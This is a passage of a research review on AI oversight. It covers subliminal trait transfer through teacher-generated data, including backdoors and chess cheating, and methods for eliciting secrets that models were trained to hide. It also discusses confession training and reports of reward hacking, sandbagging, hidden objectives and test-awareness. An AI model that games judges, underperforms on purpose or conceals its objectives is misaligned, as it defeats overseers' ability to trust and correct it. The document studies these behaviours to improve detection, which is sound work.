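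Models can pass on behaviors as well as preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. They also steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Students of an unaltered teacher, or of one altered at random, did so in at most 7.3%. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote.

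Dubiński and colleagues report that in the original experiments, the love of owls did not pass between models with different bases, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested smaller differences, using small open models that differ in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did, and measured how far those students had moved.

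| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared base is therefore not necessary, but the effect is much weaker without it. The advantage of a shared base disappeared when students wrote their own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Part of that signal is hardly hidden, though, because it includes the probability the teacher gives to the word "bear", even in text that never mentions bears. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the training, almost none of the preference passed from a small model to a larger one, but some still passed between instances of the same model.

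### Why training pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the data are about (as summarised in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* by Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026).

A simple case shows why. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and d is the small change to the weights that gave the teacher its trait. For a given input, let J be the matrix of how strongly each output depends on each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. A training step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

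step = η JᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · step = η ‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher unless their outputs already agree, and this holds for an input about numbers as much as for one about owls. A student that starts from other weights has a different J, so the overlap can have either sign.

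The theorem covers only a single small step, and it doesn't show that the student picks up the love of owls before anything else in d. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but in most experiments the teacher gets its trait from a prompt.

### Asking a model what is in the data

If a shared base let a model recognize a trait by reading the data, a copy of the teacher should be able to name the animal from the numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that Cloud and colleagues found language models can't do this. In their own test, they gave GPT-5.4-mini examples of the data and had it try repeatedly to write a system prompt that would explain them. It never named the animal in 20 runs. But GPT-5.4-mini was not a copy of the teacher, so this result doesn't settle whether a copy could.

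Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested the teacher's own model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The model was given two possible system prompts, one about loving owls and one about loving trains, and had to identify which had produced a given sequence. Amram added up its scores over sets of 30 sequences, then measured the probability that a set from the owl teacher gets a higher owl score than a set from the train teacher. Guessing would give 0.5. The model reached 0.61, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.68.

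Amram then got an answer without asking for one. The base model, which is Olmo before its training as an assistant, computed how probable each sequence was after a description of an owl-loving assistant and after a description of a train-loving one:

Λ = log P(sequence | loves owls) − log P(sequence | loves trains)

The probability of ranking two single sequences correctly was only 0.62, but it rose to 0.96 when the quantity was summed over 30 sequences. The assistant model did better still when it computed the same quantity with the two real prompts. So the weights that scored 0.61 when the model answered a question separated the two teachers almost perfectly when used to calculate probabilities.

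Another of Amram's tests is closer to an overseer's task. The teacher's prompt described it as secretly wishing to harm the user, but instructed it to act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. Filters removed every answer that looked suspicious. Across 30 answers, the base model scored 0.94 at distinguishing this teacher from one without such a prompt. The assistant model, when asked directly, scored 0.36, which is worse than guessing.

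Asking doesn't always work so poorly. In distinguishing owls from eagles in number sequences, the assistant model scored 0.77 and the base model 0.84. The calculation also needs a list of candidate prompts. With six candidates and 30 answers, it picked the right one 56% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

A copy that reads the numbers and reports nothing unusual may therefore be honest. The teacher probably doesn't notice anything unusual either, because it is the same model. It doesn't seem to choose digits according to a code, and it may know no more than its copy about what traits the numbers pass on.

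### The dispute over the cause

Most of these experiments don't retrain the whole student. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheaper method that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) BA

Here B and A are thin matrices, r is the rank, and α sets the size of the correction. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million entries, but training a rank-8 correction to it means learning only 64,000 numbers.

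In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argue that the effect comes from LoRA. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the rate at which the student named wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at rank 32 but reached only 22% at rank 256. With full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the system prompt. The 50.4% figure came from using the same prompt in training and testing, and it fell to about 13% when the prompt was left out of the test.

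Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for this transfer. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The researchers measured the average shift that the owl prompt, or a similar one, causes in the teacher's activations, and the average shift that training causes in the student's. The two shifts came to point in similar directions. Adding the student's shift to an untrained model gave it much of the preference, and cancelling the shift in a trained student removed more than half. When the researchers cancelled the teacher's shift while it wrote the training data, its students picked up almost none of the preference.

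On this account, a vector that represents "owl" in a model also affects everything else the model writes, including digits. The filter removes references to owls but leaves these side effects. A student with the same base can reproduce the digits by learning the same vector, which also represents "owl" in the student. In a model with a different base, a vector with those side effects needn't have anything to do with owls. Consistent with this account, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that meaningless details of the weights carry much of the signal.

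These two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer of preferences with full fine-tuning in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which they attributed to the student learning the vector too weakly. Nief and colleagues found that a single direction in the adapter accounts for most of the effect at ranks below 64, roughly as expected if the student were learning a vector.

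Traits can also transfer without adapters, so "artefact" is too strong a word. Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a model of only 160 million parameters. Hu and colleagues obtained it by training only the table that turns tokens into vectors, even in two Llama models that had barely changed under the usual method. A single steering vector doesn't fully explain the transfer either. Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model to count letters, and a student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy, while the best steering vector they could find reached 48.8%.

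The size of the effect also depends on the model family. Van der Weijden and colleagues found a large effect in Qwen, a smaller one in Gemma and almost none in Ministral 8B. They suggest that developers may be able to avoid the problem if someone finds out why Ministral differs. Some preferences in Qwen reversed, and students trained on numbers from teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals.

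The Ministral result may reflect the student's training more than the data. The two Llama models looked nearly as resistant, yet Hu and colleagues recovered the animal from the numbers those models wrote. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, also found transfer in Mistral-7B, an older model from the company behind Ministral, by measuring small changes in the probability of each answer instead of counting answers. So if a developer trains a student, asks it some questions and sees no change, that is only weak evidence that the data were clean.

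### How good a key is a shared base?

A shared base model has few of the properties that make a cryptographic key secure.

The shared base isn't secret, since anyone can download the base of an open model, and a company that oversees its own agent already has it. An outsider may not need the base's billions of weights, which nobody could guess. In Amram's test with the secretly harmful teacher, a Qwen base model used to read Olmo's answers scored 0.82, compared with 0.94 for Olmo's own base. The trait can also be easy to guess if it involves a common animal, because there are few to try.

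The student and teacher don't have to match exactly. Students that shared only their initial weights with the teacher still picked up some of its preference. The trait also transfers imprecisely. Zhao and Zhong compared 30 possible answers for each teacher and found that in 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the one matching the teacher's trait. For example, a teacher that loved emerald could make its student favour green. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved 39% of the time, almost as often as students of a teacher that loved cats (42%).

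The same blurring should make subliminal learning a bad way to pass on a real key. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate a small random network with 420 parameters. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, and those of a student trained on unrelated text explained 38%. A partial copy like this is enough for a preference but would be useless for a cipher.

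An inspector who has the data and the base model needs no other secret information to detect the signal. No one has shown that finding the trait is computationally hard.

The largest difference is that someone with a key uses it to read the message in a text, whereas a model with the right base absorbs the signal when it is trained on the data. That model may still be unable to detect the signal by reading the numbers.

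### Training a fresh copy to see what changes

An overseer with the base model can use this effect to test suspect data by training a fresh copy on it and examining what changes. Which version to copy depends on where the trait comes from. If the trait is in the agent's weights, the developer needs a copy of the model from before it acquired the trait. Another instance of the agent already has the trait, so d in the theorem is zero and training on the agent's outputs should change very little. If the trait comes from a prompt, a copy of the agent without the prompt is enough.

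Questioning the trained copy helps only if the developer knows what to ask. Comparing its word probabilities with the base model's depends less on a good guess. *Diff Mining* (2026) made this comparison for a copy that had picked up a preference for cats from training on numbers, and found that words such as "cats", "kitten" and "furry" stood out.

Amjith and colleagues read the trait from the weights without running the student. They first use the base model to find a direction in its activations for each candidate word w, written τ_w. They then measure how strongly the student's weight changes ΔW write along that direction, and add this up over the matrices m that they examine:

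s(w) = Σ ‖τ_wᵀ ΔW_m‖²

The guess is the word with the highest score. Among 12,688 English words, the right one came first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The wrong guesses were close, with "kitten" for the cat students and "turquoise" for one teal student. A version of the score also separated students with a trait from those without one almost perfectly.

The weights revealed the trait more often than the students' answers did. The weight method ranked the trait first for 25 of the 30 students. When the researchers instead ranked 30 possible answers by how much training had raised their probability, the trait came first for only 5. The weight method also doesn't require the student to cooperate by answering questions.

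Real training data usually teach useful skills too, and these can swamp a small trait. Egan and colleagues deal with this by having the same teacher write several datasets on different tasks and training a separate copy of the base on each. A trait should change every copy in much the same way, while skills should vary from task to task. Let Δ̄ be the average weight change and S the matrix that records how the changes vary between copies. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

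û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose a skill has an average of 5 and a variance of 4, and a trait has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01. In the plain average, the skill outweighs the trait 5 to 1. If the two vary independently, applying S⁻¹ divides each average by its variance, giving 1.25 for the skill and 100 for the trait.

The result is an unlabeled direction in the model's weights. To find out what it means, the developer moves the weights far along it and reads what the model writes. In tests on animal preferences, the model began to mention the animal in reply to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. A smaller adjustment removed the preference without harming performance on the tasks. But the method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, so the developer still has to judge whether the direction reflects a real trait.

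Hu and colleagues try to recover the teacher's system prompt without changing the model's weights. On average, no other system prompt makes the data as probable as the one that produced them. Trying every prompt isn't feasible, so they put 128 trainable vectors where the system prompt would go and adjust them until the model predicts the data well. They then ask the same model to state its system prompt, and keep the sentences that predict the data best. This method identified the teacher's preferred animal in 18 of 20 runs, which shows that the copy can state the trait once training has moved the signal from the data into its own prompt. The method was much less reliable when the researchers had given the teacher its preference by steering its activations.

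Nearly all of these tests involve simple traits like a favourite animal. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a behaviour that isn't tied to any single word, and none of the study's tests of the finished model detected it. A trait that appears only after a trigger may be even harder to detect. Egan and colleagues assume that the teacher expresses its trait consistently across tasks, and they leave backdoors to later work. The French-speaking students show, however, that a backdoor can also pass through numbers.

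## Models trained to keep a secret they know

The models with a SUDO trigger could not name it, so the developer could not learn it by questioning an honest copy. Another model may be able to state its secret but decline to. Every copy then knows the secret and starts out equally reluctant to reveal it, so the developer needs a way to get at least one copy to do so.

### Three secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it.

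The forbidden-word model plays a guessing game, giving hints about a word such as "gold" but never saying it. The researchers trained it on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints (alchemists dreamed of making this from lead) and the user guesses wrong. The word never appears in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

Another model's secret is the user's gender. Its two versions trained on 500 questions that users asked about themselves, one with answers that always suited women and the other with answers that always suited men. The first learned to answer that the user needs 18 mg of iron a day, the usual figure for women under 50, and the second learned to answer 8 mg. No example stated the user's gender.

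The third model follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Each of its 43,000 training examples pairs an ordinary question with one of these encoded instructions. For example, if a user asks when smartphones were first made and the encoded instruction is to answer as a telegram, the model puts "STOP" between its sentences.

The researchers also trained each model to refuse direct questions about its secret, with 150 examples for the word and the gender and 5,000 for the instruction. They mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. In an earlier draft, they left out the chat for the word and gender models, and the secret word was unrealistically easy to read from the model's activations.

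The researchers checked that the models were using their secrets by setting tasks that required that knowledge. They asked the forbidden-word model to pick any word and hint at it, and gave the gender model two-choice questions such as which sex chromosomes the user has. The third model had to follow encoded instructions that it hadn't seen in training. The original models scored at or near chance. The trained models did about as well as original models that had the secret in their prompt.

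### Starting the answer for the model

An auditor, a smaller language model, then tried to guess each secret from a single exchange. It was told what kind of secret to look for. It got one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 scored the best of those five on how close it was in meaning to the actual instruction.

Direct questions revealed little, because the models mostly refused to answer and an auditor learns nothing from a refusal. Some of the questions were written as if by a developer who needed the word for a bug report, or asked the model to settle a bet about whether the user was a man or a woman.

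Two other methods worked far better. In prefilling, whoever runs the model writes the first few words of its reply and lets the model continue. For the gender model, these words introduced a statement of the user's gender and stopped just before the answer. In the other method, the model writes part of the user's side of the conversation. After the assistant refuses, the user's next message begins "For your information, I am", and the model completes it.

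| What the auditor had to go on | Forbidden word | Encoded instruction (similarity out of 100) | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direct question and the model's answer | 1.1% | 13.4 | 50.5% |
| An answer that the researchers had started | 4.3% | 95.9 | 95.5% |
| A user's message that the model completed | 7.2% | 96.8 | 97.7% |
| An answer after many examples of assistants giving secrets away | 1.5% | 18.0 | 56.1% |
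| An answer with random noise in the model's activations | 1.4% | 16.8 | 57.1% |

Training didn't erase the model's knowledge of the user's gender, since a few words at the start of a reply were enough to make the model reveal it. The refusal examples only taught the model how an assistant begins its reply to a direct question. They didn't cover replies already under way or messages from the user. The refusal therefore seems tied to the assistant's role, while the knowledge is available in any role.

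This helps a developer who uses copies of an agent to oversee it, because she chooses each copy's role and how its reply begins. The copies also don't remember earlier attempts, so she can try hundreds of openings without making later copies more cautious.

However, a developer who doesn't know the secret would have trouble deciding which opening to trust. Cywiński and colleagues tested ten openings on the gender model, and the share of correct answers ranged from 45% to 88%, where guessing gives 50%. They could pick the best one because they knew the right answer. The developer couldn't do that, but she could practise on models in which she had planted secrets herself.

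The result for the encoded instruction is also less impressive than its score suggests, because Base64 has no key. It takes the bits of a text six at a time and replaces each group with one of 64 characters from a published table, so "del" always becomes "ZGVs". The Llama model could already decode some Base64 before the researchers trained it, and they had to choose an auditor that couldn't. Prefilling got the model to write out a text that any programmer could have decoded with a standard tool. If an agent carried a real key and could decrypt messages in its activations, prefilling might also get a copy to write them out, but the researchers didn't test that.

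### The word that would not come out

The forbidden-word model revealed its secret less than 8% of the time with either method. Prefilling stopped it from refusing, but it then usually wrote a wrong word, such as "secret".

Cywiński and colleagues noticed that the model occasionally gave the right word in another language, so they tried asking for it in 20 languages. This did not work on its own, but it worked much more often when they also wrote the start of the model's answer. Their explanation is that training had lowered the probability of one English token. Presumably, every hint that avoided "gold" made the model a little less likely to write "gold" but did not affect the words for gold in other languages.

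On this account, the model was no longer refusing but still couldn't produce the word. A copy acting as the overseer would probably have the same difficulty, so even if it recognised the secret in the agent's hints and was willing to disclose it, it would be unlikely to write "gold" in its report.

The secret may also not be active when the model refuses, because refusing doesn't require it. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same lead authors, gives this some support. It used 20 forbidden-word models, each with a different word. When the researchers began the models' answers for them with no prior conversation, the models gave the word 2% of the time. After three turns of the game, they gave it 57.5% of the time. But by then the prompt also contained the models' hints, and a separate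 model that saw only hints guessed the word 54.5% of the time. The forbidden-word models may simply have inferred the word from their own hints.

### Reading the secret from activations

A model that acts on a secret must represent it somewhere in its activations, so an overseer could try to read it there without the model's cooperation. Cywiński and colleagues tested several ways to do this. One was the logit lens. A model's last step turns the final layer's activations into a probability for each token, and the logit lens applies that step to a middle layer to see which tokens were already likely at that point. A similar method lists the tokens whose vectors are closest to the activations.

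They also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Many features come with a short description, such as "references to women". To find the informative ones, the researchers scored each feature f by

score(f) = (average activation of f at the chosen tokens) × log(1 / d)

where d is how often the feature is active in ordinary text. A feature with an average activation of 2 that is active 1% of the time scores 9.2, while one with an activation of 5 that is active half the time scores only 3.5.

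The auditor received the results together with the exchange. The first number in each cell below is for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or advice on posture, and the second is for direct questions about the secret.

| Extra information for the auditor | Forbidden word (%) | Encoded instruction (similarity) | User's gender (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
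| Closest tokens | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| Autoencoder features, as descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| Autoencoder features, as tokens | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |

On ordinary requests, these methods doubled the auditor's success with the forbidden word. The same information from the original model made the auditor worse at finding the word, so the signal came from the secret. On direct questions, the methods gave almost no advantage. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to refusals, since the model needs to use the word to give a hint but can refuse without it.

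The other two secrets were about as easy to read on direct questions as on ordinary ones, probably because of where the researchers read the activations. For the gender model, they read them at words such as "my" in the user's question, and for the instruction, at the encoded text. The model processes both before it refuses. For the forbidden word, they read the activations just before the reply, when a model that is about to refuse doesn't need the word. An overseer that reads activations should therefore give the agent a task that requires the secret instead of asking for it.

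Even so, no method of reading activations revealed the gender or the instruction as well as prefilling did. The signal was sometimes ambiguous, and the closest tokens could include words for both genders.

### Copies trained to read activations

An overseer that starts as a copy can learn to read activations itself. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of ordinary models to answer questions about activations inserted into their prompts. If v is an activation from the model under study and h is the reader's own activation at that position, the reader continues with

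h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so the inserted vector keeps its direction but takes on the length of h.

The readers trained on about a million examples, none of which came from a model with a planted secret. They named the forbidden word 21% of the time on direct questions to Cywiński and colleagues' models, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. They scored 59 on the encoded instruction, compared with 52 for the best earlier method. Karvonen and colleagues warn that the readers often guess wrong and answer even when they have little information.

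Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that readers did worse when trained on activations from the model they had to oversee. They trained new forbidden-word models from Qwen3-8B, with words such as "leaf" and "moon", and then trained readers on those models' activations. In the setting with the clearest effect, a reader trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for a reader trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret.

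A simple classifier could still recover the secret word from the reader's activations, and undoing the reader's training in some of its middle layers made the word more probable again. When a model kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the leaf reader tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon". A plausible explanation is that the reader learned to ignore the word because it was present in nearly all the activations the reader trained on but never in the right answers. For the same reason, an overseer closely adapted to one agent could miss a secret that is always present in that agent's activations, even if the overseer is honest.

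Newer methods train a reader without questions and answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of the model under study. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

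An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training doesn't directly reward truth. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) trains a reader to write example texts instead of descriptions. These texts should produce activations in the direction being interpreted, and an overseer can check this by running the model on them.

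Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards methods like these. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already bases monitors on it. He adds that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

### Stronger secrecy, and secrecy that nobody planted

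Cywiński and colleagues' models were small, with 9 or 70 billion parameters, and learned their secrets in a single round of fine-tuning. A secret learned over long and varied training might be spread more widely through the network and be harder to extract. The auditor was also weaker than the model it studied. This makes the results relevant to how people might oversee systems more capable than themselves, but they don't show how well a copy would do as the auditor.

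No one had trained these models to resist prefilling either. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. At first the models often confessed when asked. The researchers then used an automated attacker to find prompts and prefilled openings that led to confessions, had another model rewrite the replies without the confessions, and trained the models on the rewritten replies. For half of the models, they also penalised the original confessions.

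The auditor here was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which could hold long conversations with the model and make ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat. Letting it prefill the model's replies, or have the model write the user's messages, didn't help. Its success rate rose to between 52% and 58% when another model supplied many different prompts for such techniques. But most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and it largely disappeared for models that had learned from example conversations and been penalised for confessing. The scores above 90% in the earlier experiments were therefore partly due to how lightly those models had been trained to keep quiet.

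Some models keep secrets that were not planted for an experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor certain political subjects, and Qwen3 models often make false statements about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, though they sometimes answer correctly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for getting the truth from two Qwen3 models, using 90 questions about censored subjects. One of the best methods replaced the chat format with a document in which a censored AI dodges the question and an unbiased AI is about to answer it. The model then wrote the unbiased AI's answer. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none of them eliminated false answers.

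In the same study, the censored model also acted as its own overseer. The researchers showed it its answers and asked whether they were false, and it judged them almost as well as an uncensored model did. It used the same weights to make the false statements and to identify them. As with prefilling, the censorship affected the model's answers but apparently not its knowledge. The developers presumably never trained these models to defend their false answers when asked to judge them. A model with that training might be much worse at judging its own answers.

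## Training a copy to report what it did

Prefilling a reply can get a secret out of a model without changing its weights, but it works poorly on models trained to resist it. A developer can instead train the model to be candid about what it has done.

A copy of the agent needs this training as much as the agent does, because it shares the agent's dispositions and will probably repeat the agent's denials. But the training also changes the copy's weights, making it less similar to the agent. The developer then has to check that the retrained copy still has the agent's knowledge.

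### A second output rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to write a second output, called a confession. After the model answers a user, a system message asks it to report on that answer. In the report, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult choices. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers added this step to a quarter of the training.

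Training rewards the main answer for the usual mix of correctness, style, helpfulness and safety. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the answer's reward. An agent that cheats on a test and admits it therefore keeps any reward from cheating and gets a second reward for the admission.

With this method the developer doesn't need to retrain a separate copy, because the same weights do the task and write the confession. The confession also comes directly after the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that the model can draw on all the activations from its original run, including reasoning it never wrote down. The method also worked when the model had answered without a chain of thought, which matters more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

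In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all answers, including those that followed the instructions. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour.

### When an admission pays better than a denial

The model that scores confessions can be fooled like any other judge. Barak and colleagues accept this but argue that honesty is still the easiest way to earn the reward.

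Take a programming task that the agent has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests. Tricking the tests earns five times as much on average, so training favours it. The agent then has to write its confession. Let p be the probability that the judge accepts a false denial, and q the probability that it accepts a true admission. If an accepted confession earns 1 point, a denial earns p on average and an admission earns q, so honesty pays when

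q > p

If a false denial fools the judge half the time, an agent that cheated does better to admit it as long as the judge verifies more than half of true admissions. Barak and colleagues expect this share, q, to be high because an agent that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did so. The judge then has to check only the stated fault, which is easier than searching the whole answer.

The two rewards must be kept separate. Suppose that p is 0.5 and q is 0.9, and that the agent has already earned 1 point by cheating. With separate rewards, it averages 1.5 points if it denies cheating and 1.9 if it admits it. Now suppose the developer takes back the first point whenever the agent admits cheating or the judge catches it lying. The agent then does better by lying, because a denial earns 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1, while an admission averages only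 0.9.

The argument is weakest for misconduct that the judge can't detect. If an agent hides a message with a key that the judge lacks, the judge can't tell its false denial from an honest agent's true one, so it has to accept both equally often. If the judge accepts 98% of true denials, p is also 0.98, and q can't be much higher. The agent could prove its admission by handing over the key, so a developer could give extra reward for admissions that the judge can verify. Since this reward would apply only to the confession, it shouldn't directly teach the agent to misbehave so that it has something to confess.

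### Training against a weak judge

The OpenAI researchers tested the argument with a judge that was bad at counting. In one task the model had to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, with sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length, and the judge's accuracy at catching violations fell as training went on.

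The same weak judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose until the model admitted nearly all its violations. In the chef example, the model confessed that the first sentence didn't seem to have 12 words. Once the model had pointed out the fault, even a judge that counted poorly could confirm it.

This result supports the claim about incentives, but not the idea that a copy knows more than other overseers. Any overseer could have found the same violations by counting words in the letter.

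In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training in tests the model hadn't trained on. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because the model rarely accused itself falsely even before training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to say it had failed an objective because of the misbehaviour. Before training, it more often said it was unsure whether it had misbehaved.

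Confessions seemed to get worse in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the confessions that appeared to fail, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but the motive is the more important part for an overseer to know.

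### Learning from 770 small admissions

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used far less training in *Spilling the Beans*. They wrote two conversations for each of 385 school-level questions, one in which the assistant answers correctly and one in which it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 conversations, none of which involves a secret aim.

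They then tested the model on four long tasks. In each, it helped a user, for example by planning travel or tutoring. Its system prompt also gave it an objective that the user would not want and told it to keep the objective secret. Control runs had no such objective. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had been pursuing a hidden objective.

They scored the answers with F1, which combines recall (the share of hidden objectives the model admits) with precision (the share of its admissions that are true):

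F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The retrained model scored 0.98 on average. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0 because it always denied having a hidden objective. For example, given equal numbers of runs with a hidden objective and control runs, a model would score 0.98 if it admitted 97% of its hidden objectives and falsely admitted to having one in only 1% of the control runs.

GPT-4.1 denied having the secret objective it was given, and it also failed to detect the objective as an outside monitor. Another instance read the conversations, apparently without the secret instructions, and rated how suspicious they were from 0 to 100. It gave none of the original model's runs more than 50, but the researchers had deliberately chosen objectives that were hard to spot.

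The researchers also divided each objective into three details and asked about it ten times per run. They counted a detail as revealed if it came up in at least half of those attempts. The retrained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original revealed none.

All these details were in the system prompt, where a developer could have read them, so the experiment tests whether a model is willing to report information in its prompt. Li, Phuong and Tan caution that the results may not apply to objectives trained into the weights, which a model might pursue without being able to state them, like the models that couldn't name SUDO.

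Part of the effect may come from the retrained model being more willing to ignore the order to keep its objective secret. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the retrained model followed the system instruction 61% of the time, compared with 72% for the original. The researchers traced this drop to the training on false answers, and they doubt that it explains most of the result.

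Two variations of the training suggest that the model learned something closer to honesty. In one, the researchers supplied the false answers as text and trained the model only on the admissions. The model then revealed no details in any task, so it seems it has to learn to admit its own errors. In the other, they used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually in the same way. Training it to call its answers false, which was correct but not what it believed, largely removed the effect. Training it to call them true, as it believed, restored much of the effect.

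### A candid copy questioned about the original's work

Li, Phuong and Tan also tried using the retrained model only as an overseer. The original GPT-4.1 did the tasks, and the retrained copy answered questions about the transcripts as if it had done the work. The table gives the F1 scores for one question on each subject.

| Subject of the question | GPT-4.1 on its own runs | Retrained model on its own runs | Retrained model on GPT-4.1's runs |
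|---|---|---|---|
| Having a hidden objective | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Honesty and transparency | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Compliance with its rules | 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Harm | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The candid copy was much more useful than the original, but somewhat less reliable about hidden objectives than when it had done the work itself. It was also easier to mislead. The researchers sometimes added an innocent cover story to the prompt for the model to use if it gave away that it had a second aim. This reduced what the retrained model revealed about its own runs in only one of the four tasks. The copy lost that resistance when reporting on GPT-4.1's runs, and the researchers don't know why.

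A retrained copy that reads the agent's transcript computes slightly different activations from the agent's. It may also treat answers it would not have given as someone else's. Either could explain the lower scores, though honesty and transparency scores did not fall.

### Self-reports compared with reports by other models

Barak and colleagues asked in January 2026 whether a model confesses more accurately about its own transcripts than about another model's, and left the question open. If a different model can explain the agent's behaviour equally well, a developer could replace the copy with an overseer that doesn't share the agent's dispositions.

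Researchers study this as the question of privileged access. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a model can, with suitable elicitation, access internal information about itself that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

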